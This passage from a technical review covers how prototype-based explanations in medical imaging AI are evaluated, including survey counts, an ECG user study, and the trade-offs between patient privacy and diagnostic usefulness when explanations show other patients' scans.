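Few studies like this one exist. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found 486 studies of prototypes in medical imaging up to November 2026 and analysed 101 in detail. Of these, 26 offered explanations that show parts of images or whole cases. Only four of the 26 tested whether the explanations were faithful, and two tested them with people. One of those two was the ultrasound study, and the other involved one medical student and one non-expert.

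The survey leaves out searches added after training, such as SMILY. For the two commonest tasks, classifying images and outlining structures in them, it analysed in detail only studies with new prototype designs. The count may therefore miss some tests of established designs with users, but the shortage is still striking. Le and colleagues recommend evaluating explanations at five levels:

1. If the network also uses information other than prototypes, does switching off the prototypes change the prediction?
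2. Does removing the highlighted region reduce its similarity to the prototype?
3. Does removing the prototype change the prediction?
4. Do experts find the prototype clinically meaningful?
5. Do clinicians make better decisions with the explanation than with the prediction alone?

The second and third levels test faithfulness. An explanation can pass at one level and fail at another, for example, when a prototype matches the highlighted region but hardly affects the prediction. None of the 26 studies covered both the second and third levels, let alone all five, and only the ultrasound study reached the fifth.

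In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) worked at the fourth level with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity that the survey did not cover. Their network learns prototypes from unlabelled recordings, then assigns them to diagnoses and ties each one to a real training example. Seven final-year medical students compared it with a network that had learned its prototypes from labelled recordings, judging whether each prototype was a good example of the diagnosis and whether it convincingly matched the new ECG.

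The students rated 91% of the new method's prototypes and 83% of its matches as good, compared with 66% and 68% for the other network. Both p-values were .0156, the lowest this test can give with seven people, so every student favoured the new method on both questions. Yet the other network was slightly better at diagnosis on the same dataset, even though the students rated its examples lower.

Both networks had diagnosed all 20 test cases correctly. The study therefore cannot show whether the examples would help clinicians notice a wrong diagnosis or make it more convincing, as similar photographs did with birds.

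### Showing one patient's scan to explain another's

A hospital that explains a diagnosis by showing another patient's scan could reveal that patient's identity and illness. Removing the name from the scan may not prevent this. Montenegro and Cardoso (2023) point out in *Anonymizing medical case-based explanations through disentanglement* that other researchers have reported identifying patients from brain scans and chest X-rays.

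Disguising the scan can also remove the signs of disease that made it useful. Montenegro, Silva and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis*, measured this with photographs of eyes, some with glaucoma. They disguised the photographs in several ways, then used one network to recognise the patient and another to detect glaucoma. The table gives some of the results as percentages. The F1 score is high only if the network finds most of the glaucoma cases and raises few false alarms.

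| Photograph | Original patient recognised | Another patient recognised | Glaucoma accuracy | Glaucoma F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.0 | – | 93.2 | 87.8 |
| Strongest blur | 19.4 | – | 75.6 | 32.5 |
| Average of 12 patients | 0.9 | 15.3 | 77.1 | 32.8 |
| Identity replaced with a random patient's | 0.5 | 74.7 | 79.2 | 62.2 |
| Average of six identity-replaced versions, same condition | 2.6 | 14.4 | 86.2 | 78.8 |

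About 76% of the photographs in the dataset showed no glaucoma, so a program that never reported it would be about 76% accurate. The strongest blur and the average of 12 patients therefore destroyed most of the evidence of disease. Replacing the patient's identity with another patient's preserved more of this evidence but exposed the second patient. Averaging several replaced versions gave the best compromise, although it lost the exact features of the original eye.

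Montenegro and Cardoso later proposed replacing the identity with an invented one. Their network encodes an image as three lists of numbers, for identity, medical features and everything else. During training, it learns to change one list without affecting the others. A second network then generates a new identity, and the first rebuilds the image with that identity and the original medical features.

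A hospital may also be unable to share its images at all. In federated learning, several hospitals train a network together without pooling their data. *Towards Case-based Interpretability for Medical Federated Learning* (2024) uses an image generator to create artificial chest X-rays to explain such a network's predictions. A generator can reproduce its training images too closely, so researchers still have to show that the artificial X-rays do not reveal any patient's identity.

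These remedies make the explanation less faithful. The doctor no longer sees the case that the network learned from, and the alteration may have removed or changed whatever made the two cases similar. Designers can run the altered image through the network to check that it still produces activations close to those for the new patient's image. But the network may respond to the same disease in both images even if the alteration has removed a sign that a doctor would look for. An invented patient also has no medical history, so a doctor can't find out whether the original diagnosis proved correct or how the treatment went.
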